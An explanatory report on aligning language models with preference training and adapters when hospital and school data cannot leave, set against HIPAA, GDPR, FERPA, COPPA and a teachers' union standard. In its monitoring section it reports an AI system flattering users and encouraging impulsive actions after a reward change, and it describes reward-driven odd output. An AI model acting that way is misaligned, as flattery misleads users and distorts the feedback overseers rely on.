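# Aligning AI models in hospitals, schools and other regulated institutions when the data cannot leave

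## What is alignment training, and why does it usually need pooled data?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This pre-training gives the model broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Alignment training is the further training that teaches it to behave as intended, including when to refuse, defer or warn. Developers usually do this with example answers and human judgments that they keep in one place, where their staff and sometimes outside auditors can read them. Hospitals and schools hold the examples that would show a model how to behave on a ward or in a classroom, but privacy law or a contract often forbids them from sharing those examples.

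Two imaginary systems illustrate the difficulty. A hospital assistant drafts the advice that patients take home at discharge, but it must stop and send the case to a clinician when something in the record calls for one. A school tutor helps pupils with mathematics, and it should guide them without giving the answer away and respond well if a pupil discloses harm. Any good general model can already write the sentences for both jobs, but it is hard to teach the model when to do each of these things.

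### Example answers and preference pairs

The simplest way to teach a behaviour is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For the hospital assistant, each example would be a patient's notes followed by the discharge advice a good clinician wrote. Training adjusts the model to give the clinician's words a higher probability when it receives similar notes.

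Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers, but doesn't show it what makes a similar answer worse. Expert answers are also slow to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A preference pair records that choice along with the prompt and both answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes Anthropic's public hh-rlhf collection, which has 160,800 such pairs for training, with the answers marked "chosen" and "rejected".

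Developers can use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring one. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point, because the scores are only reliable for answers like those that people compared. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT, with fine-tuning on ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

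### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the objective just described (a high score, minus a penalty for drifting) and solved it for the best possible model. In that solution an answer's score depends on how much more probable the answer has become than it was at the start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

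$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log R(y_w) - \beta\log R(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the answer the person preferred (the winner) and *y_l* is the other one (the loser). 𝒟 is the whole collection of pairs, and 𝔼 takes the average over it. π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, where θ is the set of weights that training may change. π_ref is the same probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model after fine-tuning. The ratio of the two, *R*(*y*), therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so its output can be read as the probability that the model agrees with the human judge. The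 minus sign and logarithm make the loss small when that probability is high. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. With a larger β, a given shift in probability counts for more, so the loss falls sooner and training pushes the model less to change further.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.51 when β is 0.3. The method also gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

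DPO is now a standard method, and it has a consequence for privacy. Whoever computes the loss needs the full prompt, both answers and which answer was preferred, so a summary of the data is not enough.

Preference training does not always improve a fine-tuned model, and much depends on someone seeing what went wrong and writing pairs to correct it. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) describes a tutor close to the mathematical half of the school tutor, fine-tuned on about 200,000 tutor turns and then trained with DPO on 29,390 preference pairs. GPT-5, acting as judge, found 13.7% of the answers from the 8-billion-parameter base model free of factual errors. After fine-tuning, the figure was 59.7% in the version that also received the correct solution, and DPO raised it only to 60.1%. The researchers then read the failures,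 saw that the tutor kept copying wrong numbers, and added 20,000 pairs aimed at that fault, which raised the figure to 70.1%. On another model, GPT-4.1-nano, DPO cut factual accuracy from 84.4% to 66.7%.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning and DPO both change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Changing all of them takes a lot of computing power and leaves each institution with its own complete model to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, now commonly called an adapter. A layer's weights form a large grid of numbers, *W*₀, which LoRA replaces with *W*₀ + *BA*, where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as *W*₀, but *B* and *A* together contain far fewer numbers. If *W*₀ is 5,000 by 5,000, it has 25 million entries, while a *B* with 8 columns and an *A*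 with 8 rows have 80,000 in total.

For GPT-3, using an adapter reduced the file that training produces from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although running the model still requires the original weights. Anyone who has both the adapter and those weights can remove the adapter and recover the original model exactly. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used adapters to train a 13-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes, changing under 1% of its weights.

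It is less certain whether such a small addition has room for everything preference training requires. DPO has to make one answer more likely and another less likely at the same time, and *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) lists the adapter size this requires as an open problem. The tutor study used adapters for both stages.

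### What a preference pair gives away

Suppose a 74-year-old woman is ready to go home after pneumonia, and a model uses her notes to write two drafts of her discharge instructions. She takes ramipril for blood pressure and ibuprofen for a bad knee, and her creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has nearly doubled in three days. The first draft kindly and clearly tells her to finish the antibiotics, continue her usual medicines and see her doctor in two weeks. The second covers only the antibiotics and refers the case to a clinician for the rest, because her kidneys are getting worse and both of her usual medicines can strain them. The clinician prefers the second draft. If the blood results and drug list are removed from the prompt, a model trained on that preference learns the wrong lesson, because the clinician now seems to prefer an unfinished answer to a complete and helpful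 one.

The tutor's pair could come from a fractions exercise. A twelve-year-old girl types that she has no homework because her stepfather locked her out again last night. In one answer, the tutor sympathises and returns to the fraction. In the other, it stops the lesson, tells her she was right to mention it, explains that an adult at school needs to know, and alerts the member of staff responsible for child protection. A school counsellor marks the second answer as better, perhaps partly because the girl's file contains two earlier reports. If so, the mark depends partly on a document that is not in the pair.

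Much of an AI tutor's training data is harmless by comparison. In one of the preference pairs that Petukhova and colleagues published, a student wrongly calculates that a fuel tank holds 64 gallons instead of 32. The preferred reply asks what equation the student has after adding 12 to both sides, while the rejected reply does the algebra and gives the answer. An AI model wrote the student's solution and two others wrote the replies, so the example contains no real pupil's data.

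The prompt, the answers and the judgment may each be private, so it helps to consider them separately. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, argue that often only the judgment needs protecting. Their example is a set of summaries of public Reddit posts, where the only secret is which summary a person liked. This fits the fuel tank case but not the discharge notes, where the prompt is the most sensitive part. Hiding the prompt alone would not be enough there, because the better draft repeats the kidney result. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that adding the prompt did not help them predict which answer people would choose. They suspect that answers often imply the important details of the request, as that draft does. Judgments can also be sensitive in themselves, for instance when they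 show that a clinician disagrees with a colleague's plan.

### Why developers keep the data together

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar call the usual practice the Centralization Assumption, meaning that preference data must be gathered, stored and processed in one location under the developer's control. They want to replace it, partly because central collections over-represent English-speaking, Western and wealthy people, and partly because a clinician's rating may be linked to protected health information. They concede that central alignment "makes auditing simpler", although it does not guarantee safety.

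Some faults in annotators' judgments appear only when the judgments are compared. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two widely used collections of these judgments and found that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent across similar prompts, so a few careless annotators could not explain the problem.

A person who checks a model for the developer, a regulator or the hospital has to read the training data, trace faults to their source, confirm how the model was trained, test it on real cases, and monitor it in use.

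Reading the data shows which kinds of answer were preferred. Movva and colleagues built a tool that finds recurring differences between the answers in a pair and identifies which of them predict the choice. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and voters often favoured toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% on a standard test of reward models, without reducing overall performance. Petukhova and colleagues read through their pairs by hand and noticed that answers meant to be less clear were often just paraphrases, so they gave those pairs half weight.

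Tracing a fault in a model means working back from odd behaviour to the training that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins in its metaphors. The company found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. It then found that the reward for this personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It removed the reward and filtered the training data. The search used live conversations, reward scores and fine-tuning examples, all of which OpenAI held. If the model had instead tended to reassure patients with failing kidneys, the method would have been the same, but some of these materials would have been behind a hospital's firewall.

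To confirm how a model was trained, an outsider has to check that the stated data and settings really produced it. The tutor study's code, data and trained models are public, so an outsider can rerun the training of its open models and verify that β was 0.3 and that the clarity pairs were given half weight. Its version of GPT-4.1-nano was trained through the provider's own fine-tuning service, which used a slightly different procedure that an outsider cannot repeat independently.

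A test's reliability depends on its cases and on who judges the answers. Petukhova and colleagues used two automatic judges to check whether GPT-5's tutoring answers left the student with something to do next. When GPT-5 marked its own answers, 76% passed; when a smaller model trained for such marking did, 20% passed. Ten human annotators then compared answers across 35 dialogues and preferred the best DPO tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons. This is useful evidence about the quality of replies, but no real students took part, so it cannot show whether anyone learned more. Testing the hospital assistant on real cases would mean running it on last month's discharges and comparing its drafts with what then happened to the patients, which only the hospital knows.

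Monitoring a model in use catches problems that the tests missed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Pre-release tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. Two days of monitoring after the release made the problem clear, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It suspects that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes contributed. OpenAI could watch its own traffic, but if the hospital assistant began to send too few cases to clinicians, the first signs would be in readmissions and nurses' notes, which its developer might never see.

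## What do privacy laws and contracts forbid?

When a hospital tells a developer that its records cannot leave, the restriction may come from a law, a contract or a policy the hospital adopted out of caution. The hospital can change its own policy and sometimes renegotiate a contract, but it cannot waive a law. What the hospital may share also depends on what the developer wants to do with the records.

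The hospital could keep the records and train a model on its own computers, or it could join other institutions in federated training, where each one computes changes to a shared model locally and sends out the changes, not the records. Either way, somebody may later want to give the trained weights to a vendor or publish them. Most privacy rules predate these practices, so lawyers have to work out how words such as "disclose" apply to a file of numbers.

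### US health records

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs most hospitals, health insurers and the companies that work for them. It restricts both the use and the disclosure of health information that can be tied to a particular patient. Training a model on patient records counts as a use, so a hospital needs a purpose the rule permits even if the records never leave the building.

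The hospital's own "health care operations" are such a purpose, and they include assessing and improving the quality of care. A hospital that fine-tunes a discharge assistant for its own wards can usually rely on this, as long as it uses no more information than the task needs. Quality studies do not qualify if their main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. Hospitals also cannot freely pool records for quality work, because one hospital may send a patient's record to another for the second hospital's use only if both have had a relationship with that patient.

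Many hospitals will need outside help, and HIPAA lets them give records to a business associate, a contractor that handles patient information on their behalf under a contract limiting what it may do. Such a vendor can train an adapter for the hospital on the hospital's notes. It usually cannot use the same notes to improve the general model it sells to everyone, because the contract normally cannot permit a use that HIPAA would forbid to the hospital itself, and improving a product for other customers is not part of running the hospital.

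HIPAA makes two exceptions for the vendor, but neither clearly covers developing a model. The vendor may use the information for its own "proper management and administration". It might argue that this includes improving its product, but the rule does not mention that. The vendor may also combine records from several client hospitals for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. This could justify a model shared by those hospitals, but a product for the wider market is harder to justify.

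A patient can authorise uses beyond these limits, including the training of a general model. The authorisation must be in writing and specify the information, the recipient, the purpose and when it expires. The patient can revoke it later, but revocation does not undo what the vendor has already done in reliance on it, so a model that has already been trained need not be changed. Collecting thousands of signatures is difficult in practice, and some patients are too ill or confused to sign. Those are often the patients whose cases the assistant should send to a clinician, and a model trained only on people who signed would have few examples of them.

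An ethics or privacy board can waive the need for patients' authorisation for research if it finds that the project poses minimal risk to privacy and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and the identifiable records. The waiver suits a university hospital that compares ways of training discharge assistants and publishes the results. A vendor that keeps its findings private and sells the model will struggle to show that it is doing research, which HIPAA defines as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Researchers can also obtain a "limited data set", which omits names and street addresses but keeps dates and postcodes, if they sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

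### Removing the patient from the record

The other way to take records outside HIPAA is to de-identify them, which means removing identifying details to a legal standard. The hospital may then give the data to a vendor for any purpose, including training a general model, unless a state law or a contract forbids it.

HIPAA offers two methods for de-identifying patient data. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These identifiers include names, record numbers, dates more precise than a year, ages over 89 and most places smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

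Before sharing the preference pair about the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia, the hospital has to delete her name and the dates. It can keep everything the model needs to learn from the pair, including her drug list, her blood results and the clinician's choice. HIPAA therefore allows at least this pair to leave the hospital.

Doing this reliably for a hundred thousand notes is harder. A nurse may have written that the patient is the widow of a former mayor, which is enough for a neighbour to recognise her, and software that searches for names and dates can miss it. The second method, expert determination, allows more judgment in such cases. A person with statistical expertise must conclude that the risk is very small that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The expert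 may let some dates stay if the risk remains small. But the conclusion applies to the recipients the expert considered, so approval to send notes to one vendor under contract would not settle whether that vendor could publish a model trained on them.

A vendor that holds identifiable notes as a business associate may de-identify them for its own use only if its contract with the hospital allows it.

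### European health data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data and other sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including storing it, so a hospital needs an exception to train a model locally, just as it does to share the data. It also needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR requires for processing any personal data.

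Explicit consent is one exception under the GDPR, but it is as difficult to collect as in the United States. Other exceptions cover health care and scientific research, but these often rest on national law, so what they allow varies by country. Removing data from the GDPR's scope is also harder than removing it from HIPAA's. A record remains personal data as long as someone could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. That may still be possible after a fixed list of identifiers is deleted, so notes that satisfy HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule may still be personal data in Europe.

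The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will give developers a more direct route to health records. Most of its rules on reusing records for purposes other than the patient's own care apply from March 2029, and patients can opt out of this reuse. Developers will apply to a public body for a permit, which can cover training and testing AI systems. They will then analyse the records in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they can download only non-personal data. They could also run tests on real cases there.

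The developer could therefore train a model where the records are held and then be unable to take it away, if the model's weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data. But that December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case.

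Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Language models may fail this test because they can memorise parts of individual training records and reproduce them. The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, such as how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used privacy-protecting training methods and how well the model withstood attempts to extract records.

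If the discharge assistant passes, its weights can leave the secure environment as non-personal data. If it fails, sending the weights to another hospital means sending patients' data. The same reasoning should apply to the model updates a site sends out during federated training, since someone may be able to recover information from them. The Opinion gives no numerical threshold for "very unlikely" and does not analyse the special protection of health data.

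The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus has extended this exception to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems, with safeguards that include limits on access and a duty to delete the data afterwards. A hospital could use this exception to check whether the assistant refers patients of one ethnic group to clinicians less often than other patients with the same results. The exception does not cover teaching the assistant when to refer patients.

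The AI Omnibus did not enact the European Commission's changes to the GDPR, which are in a separate proposal from November 2025. That proposal would allow sensitive data that remains in an AI training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. This might help a company that trains on web pages, but a hospital would be including health data deliberately.

### School records under FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) forbids American schools that receive money from the federal Department of Education to release education records without a parent's written consent, with a number of exceptions. An education record is material that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) describes a 2002 Supreme Court case about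 pupils who marked each other's papers and called out the grades. The Court held that the grades were not education records, at least until the teacher wrote them in the gradebook, because the school did not yet maintain them. By the same reasoning, a tutoring conversation that the school stores is probably an education record, while one that disappears after the lesson may not be.

FERPA mainly restricts disclosure, which the regulations on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page define as giving another party access to identifiable information. A district that trains an AI tutor on its own computers with its own staff therefore discloses nothing, but it must still restrict the data to staff with a legitimate educational interest.

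The district can treat a vendor it hires as a "school official" if the vendor does work that employees would otherwise do and the district directly controls how the vendor uses and keeps the records. The vendor may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), Anthropic acts as a school official and processes personal data only to provide or maintain its service. Training a tutor for the district can fit these terms, but improving a model for other customers is a different purpose.

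Another exception allows a school to share identifiable records with an organisation that conducts a study on its behalf to improve instruction. A university could use this exception to build a better AI tutor for the district. The written agreement must state the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the university must destroy the identifiable information once it is no longer needed. If the AI tutor has memorised any of that information, deleting the original files may not be enough.

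Schools may also release de-identified records without consent, but deleting a fixed list of details is not enough. The school must take account of multiple releases and other reasonably available information. Identifiable information includes anything that would let "a reasonable person in the school community" identify the student with reasonable certainty. In the conversation in which a girl tells the tutor that her stepfather locked her out, removing her name and age would hide her identity from a stranger, but her form teacher may still recognise her. Removing the stepfather and the locked door would protect her, but it would also remove what the tutor needs to learn to recognise.

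Separate releases of data can also identify a pupil when combined. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, gives a hypothetical example of three records about one child: the child's essay about a family row on holiday in Maine, a teacher's request for help with a letter to the child, whose parents decided to divorce after the trip, and notes on a reading intervention. Together, these could reveal who the child is and that the child has dyslexia. Sparks found no research that tested this on student data, but studies of other anonymised data have shown that AI models can often re-identify people.

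It is hard to say how these rules apply to model training because courts seldom interpret them. The Congressional Research Service explains that parents cannot sue a school under FERPA. The Department of Education enforces the law and can withdraw federal funding as a last resort. Clarke (2026) writes that the regulations last changed significantly in 2011. The department issued guidance on classroom technology in August 2026, but Ellerson Ng (2026) notes in *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* that it is not binding.

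### Children under 13

The girl in the example is twelve, so a second law protects her. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services for children to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting, using or disclosing personal information from anyone under 13. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added that a service needs separate consent to disclose a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission, which enforces the law, stated that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

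The tutor's operator would therefore need her parents' specific consent to pass her conversation to another company that trains models, and it could not deny her the tutor if they refused. The commission added that the requirement applies even if the companies exchange the data through a "data clean room", a controlled environment for combining datasets. A developer that still receives identifiable information cannot avoid the rule by changing the technical arrangement.

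The separate consent concerns disclosure to third parties, so it does not directly cover an operator that trains its own model, though that operator still needs ordinary consent to collect and use the data. The commission's existing guidance lets a school consent in the parents' place, but only if the company uses the information for the school's educational purposes and no other commercial purpose. The commission had proposed writing this arrangement into the rule but did not do so because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA that might conflict with it. The rule also leaves unclear whether the weight changes sent out in federated training would count as a child's personal information.

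### The teachers' union standard

A contract now goes further than either statute. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, negotiated it through the National Academy for AI Instruction. AFT founded this training body in 2025 with money from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It presented the agreement as a response to the lack of meaningful federal and state rules. Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026. Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November and applies to its existing contracts with school districts, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

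The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) forbids providers from using student or educator data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The ban covers prompts, responses, uploaded files and "any derivative thereof". It also covers data collected before the agreement and continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. It applies even to de-identified data, and providers may not use the data to create synthetic records (artificial notes or conversations written to resemble real ones). They may use synthetic records that are not based on real pupils, such as the fuel-tank exercise described earlier.

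This closes a gap that vendor contracts can leave. Anthropic's earlier agreement with schools did not count de-identified data as student data, although Sparks reports that the company had separately pledged not to train on teachers' inputs or outputs.

The ban also seems to rule out some private forms of training. Suppose a district asks Microsoft to train an adapter on its tutoring conversations, for use only in the district's schools. Read literally, the agreement forbids this, because the provider would be fine-tuning a model on student data and the agreement makes no exception for a customer's request. Federated training would face the same objection if the provider received the model updates, since they derive from student data. But the ban binds only the provider, so a district could still train an openly available model itself, subject to FERPA.

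The agreement has separate rules for telemetry, the technical and operational data about how the product runs. The provider may use telemetry for debugging, security, monitoring performance and "product improvements" once it has de-identified the data so that nobody can reasonably link it to a student or educator. It may not use telemetry, directly or indirectly, to train a generative model, profile students or infer their behaviour. For example, the provider could use telemetry to learn that the tutor often fails to load, but could not train the tutor on what pupils typed. The wording is less clear about models that do not generate text, because the main ban does not cover telemetry and the telemetry rules mention only generative models. The version that the National Academy for AI Instruction and Anthropic signed has the same ban and definition of telemetry.

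Both versions refer to a "Narrow Safety and Security Exception". Microsoft's version lets the provider process student data where "reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate, mitigate, or remediate harm to users", or to counter threats to the product's security. The examples include self-harm, grooming, bullying and threats of violence. The provider must use the minimum data necessary, keep it no longer than the safety purpose or the law requires, and be able to show that it has met every condition. It may not train or evaluate a general-purpose or generative model on the data, except to the limited extent that it is evaluating or improving "a specific safety or security classifier, safeguard, or functionality".

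The safety exception probably lets the provider use a message from a girl in danger to improve a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, so that it flags possible abuse for a member of staff. It probably doesn't let the provider use her message to make the tutor generally better at responding to distress. The agreement allows a safety function to be part of a larger model, so a provider might argue that the tutor's reply is itself a safeguard, but the instruction to interpret the exception narrowly counts against that argument. Using students' messages to improve how the tutor teaches, such as when it holds back the answer to a fraction problem, has nothing to do with safety and falls under the ban.

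The agreement also makes it harder to check the tutor. The ban covers benchmarking, so a provider cannot test a new version of the tutor on last term's real conversations. The agreement requires fairness tests across different groups of students, and the provider must fund an independent study of how its products serve them. But that study must use public or licensed datasets, authorised research, aggregate findings or synthetic records. On request, a senior officer must confirm each year that the provider has not used student data for forbidden training, and the provider must keep records of any processing under the safety exception. The academy can use these to check how the provider handled the data, but they don't show what the tutor said to pupils.

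Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a fact sheet, offers protections to every US district from 1 November 2026, but a district has to ask for them. They cover only products designed and marketed mainly for education, not general office software that a school uses. The campaigner Josh Golin, quoted in Common Dreams, objects that the deal "places an unfair burden on schools" and says legislators should have set rules for the whole industry.

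### Which methods escape which rules

Institutions that are allowed to share data are not required to. The FERPA regulations expressly allow schools to withhold de-identified records, and HIPAA does not require hospitals to give theirs to developers. A hospital that refuses to release properly de-identified notes is making a choice, though it may have good reasons, such as doubts about the software that removed the identifiers. The table separates such choices from the uses that a law or contract forbids.

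| Rule and use | Status | Local training | Federated training | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA: identifiable notes for a vendor's general model, without authorisation or a research waiver | Barred by law | Escapes if the model serves the hospital's own operations | Uncertain; each hospital needs a permitted purpose, and the changes must not reveal patients | Uncertain if anyone could extract patient information |
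| GDPR: health data without an Article 9 exception | Barred by law | Does not escape | Does not escape | The weights escape only if they are anonymous |
| COPPA: disclosing under-13s' data to a third party for AI training without separate parental consent | Barred by law | Escapes if no third party receives the data; ordinary consent still applies | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Teachers' union standard: a provider training on student or educator data | Barred by contract | Escapes if the district trains the model without the provider | Does not escape if the provider receives the changes | The provider may not train such a model; a district's own model is outside the standard |
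| European Health Data Space: training under a permit, mostly from 2029 | Allowed on conditions | Training takes place in the secure environment | Changes can leave only if they are non-personal | Weights can leave only if they are non-personal |
| AI Omnibus: sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Allowed on conditions | Allowed for this purpose only | Gives no general permission | Gives no general permission |
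| FERPA: identifiable records for a contractor or a study | Allowed on conditions | Escapes the disclosure rule if the district does the work itself | Probably escapes if the changes identify no student | Probably escapes if the weights identify no student |
| HIPAA or FERPA: properly de-identified records | Merely avoided, unless a contract or state law bars it | Free to proceed | Free to proceed | Free to proceed if training used no other private data |

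## How much can written rules and a few examples do without private records?

The laws and contracts described above protect records of real people. A teacher who writes down how a tutor should respond to a wrong answer, or invents a pupil as an example, discloses nothing about anyone in the class. Institutions can therefore give a developer rules and invented examples without a patient's authorisation or a parent's consent. How useful these are depends on how much of good practice the institutions' experts can put into words and how well a model applies those words to cases the experts never thought of.

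### Instructions and worked examples in the prompt

The cheapest method is to leave the model's weights unchanged and write instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives before every conversation. The school tutor's prompt might start with one rule: guide pupils towards the answer, but never give it. When a boy writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a model with this rule will probably ask him a question instead of telling him the answer is 5/6. The rule doesn't settle what the tutor should do when the boy has failed four times and is about to give up, or when he has the right answer and only wants to check it. It also gives the tutor no help in responding to the girl whose stepfather locked her out.

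The developer can also put worked examples in the prompt. The model tends to continue their pattern without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Three examples would improve on the rule. In one, the tutor asks the boy whether 2/5 is more or less than the half he started with. In another, a pupil has the right answer and the tutor confirms it. In the third, a pupil mentions being locked out, and the tutor stops the lesson and alerts a member of staff. But suppose a different boy asks whether he can keep doing fractions until six because the library is warm. He hasn't disclosed a problem, but a good teacher would still want to know more. The model would have to recognise the resemblance to the locked-out pupil on its own.

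Prompting matters a great deal in medicine, where labelled examples are scarce and data use agreements restrict them, as *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) points out. But *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), which tested models on 1,664 questions about health records, found that adding one worked example or a longer set of task-specific guidance to the prompt had only modest and inconsistent effects on accuracy. For some models, the extra text did not fit. The task was to find information in a record, so most of the models may have needed little guidance. The experiment did not test the separate skill of knowing when to stop and call a clinician.

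Tutoring researchers have found limits too. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, surveyed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Many early systems relied on prompts that described a teaching style, while newer ones often choose a teaching move before writing the reply. One study they discuss found that tutors changed their teaching surprisingly little when given information about a student's errors. Another found that tutors asked to keep to a learner's level drifted away from it in long conversations.

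### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can help without private records. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compared four types of prompt on the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical text. The type of prompt alone accounted for up to 44% of the variation in scores. The researchers also trained adapters for models of up to 4 billion parameters, using worked examples of the reasoning written by a larger model. Training added 8 to 12 points to the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It brought the small models to within 7.1% of GPT-4o-mini and improved three-quarters of them on two other medical tests.

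That is encouraging for a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers, but a stronger general model may not need such training. In the tutoring study by Petukhova and colleagues, GPT-5 had no special training as a tutor, and 96.2% of its replies were free of factual errors, compared with 70.1% for the best tutor the researchers trained. GPT-5 also judged the replies, so the scores may be biased in its favour. Human annotators slightly preferred the trained tutor.

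Fine-tuning can also do harm. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which training on conversations between students and tutors made models less factual and worse at reasoning. Petukhova and colleagues tested SocraticLM, an earlier tutor trained on questioning dialogues, and found that about half of its replies were factually correct. Its score was that high partly because it often asked generic questions, which contain few facts to get wrong.

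### A thousand good examples

In 2023, it seemed that a small set of excellent examples might be nearly enough to align a model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 750 from public websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The model also beat one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples using other researchers' method.

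Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use. If that were right, a few clinicians could write the discharge assistant's whole training set.

The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed a refusal of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to just 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The samples are tiny, but they test the skill that matters most here. The boy in the warm library is an implicit case, and so is a patient whose only warning sign is a blood result that has doubled since Monday.

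Later that year, *LIMIT* (2023) fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and found that how well LIMA's data worked depended on the test. The models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples beat those trained on larger instruction collections when GPT-4 judged the answers, but did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Adding 1,000 examples from the larger collections to LIMA's set improved results on both kinds of test. A small set can work well, but the people who write it have to know what tasks the model will be given.

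Small sets of examples also carry a privacy risk. If a hospital asks a nurse to invent a difficult discharge, the nurse will probably remember a real one, and a recognizable patient, such as the former mayor's widow, could end up in the training set under another name. Somebody has to check the invented examples for real patients.

### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

More recent work has looked at the content of the examples as well as their number. *Claude's constitution* (2026), a public document that Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested ways of training on such principles in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

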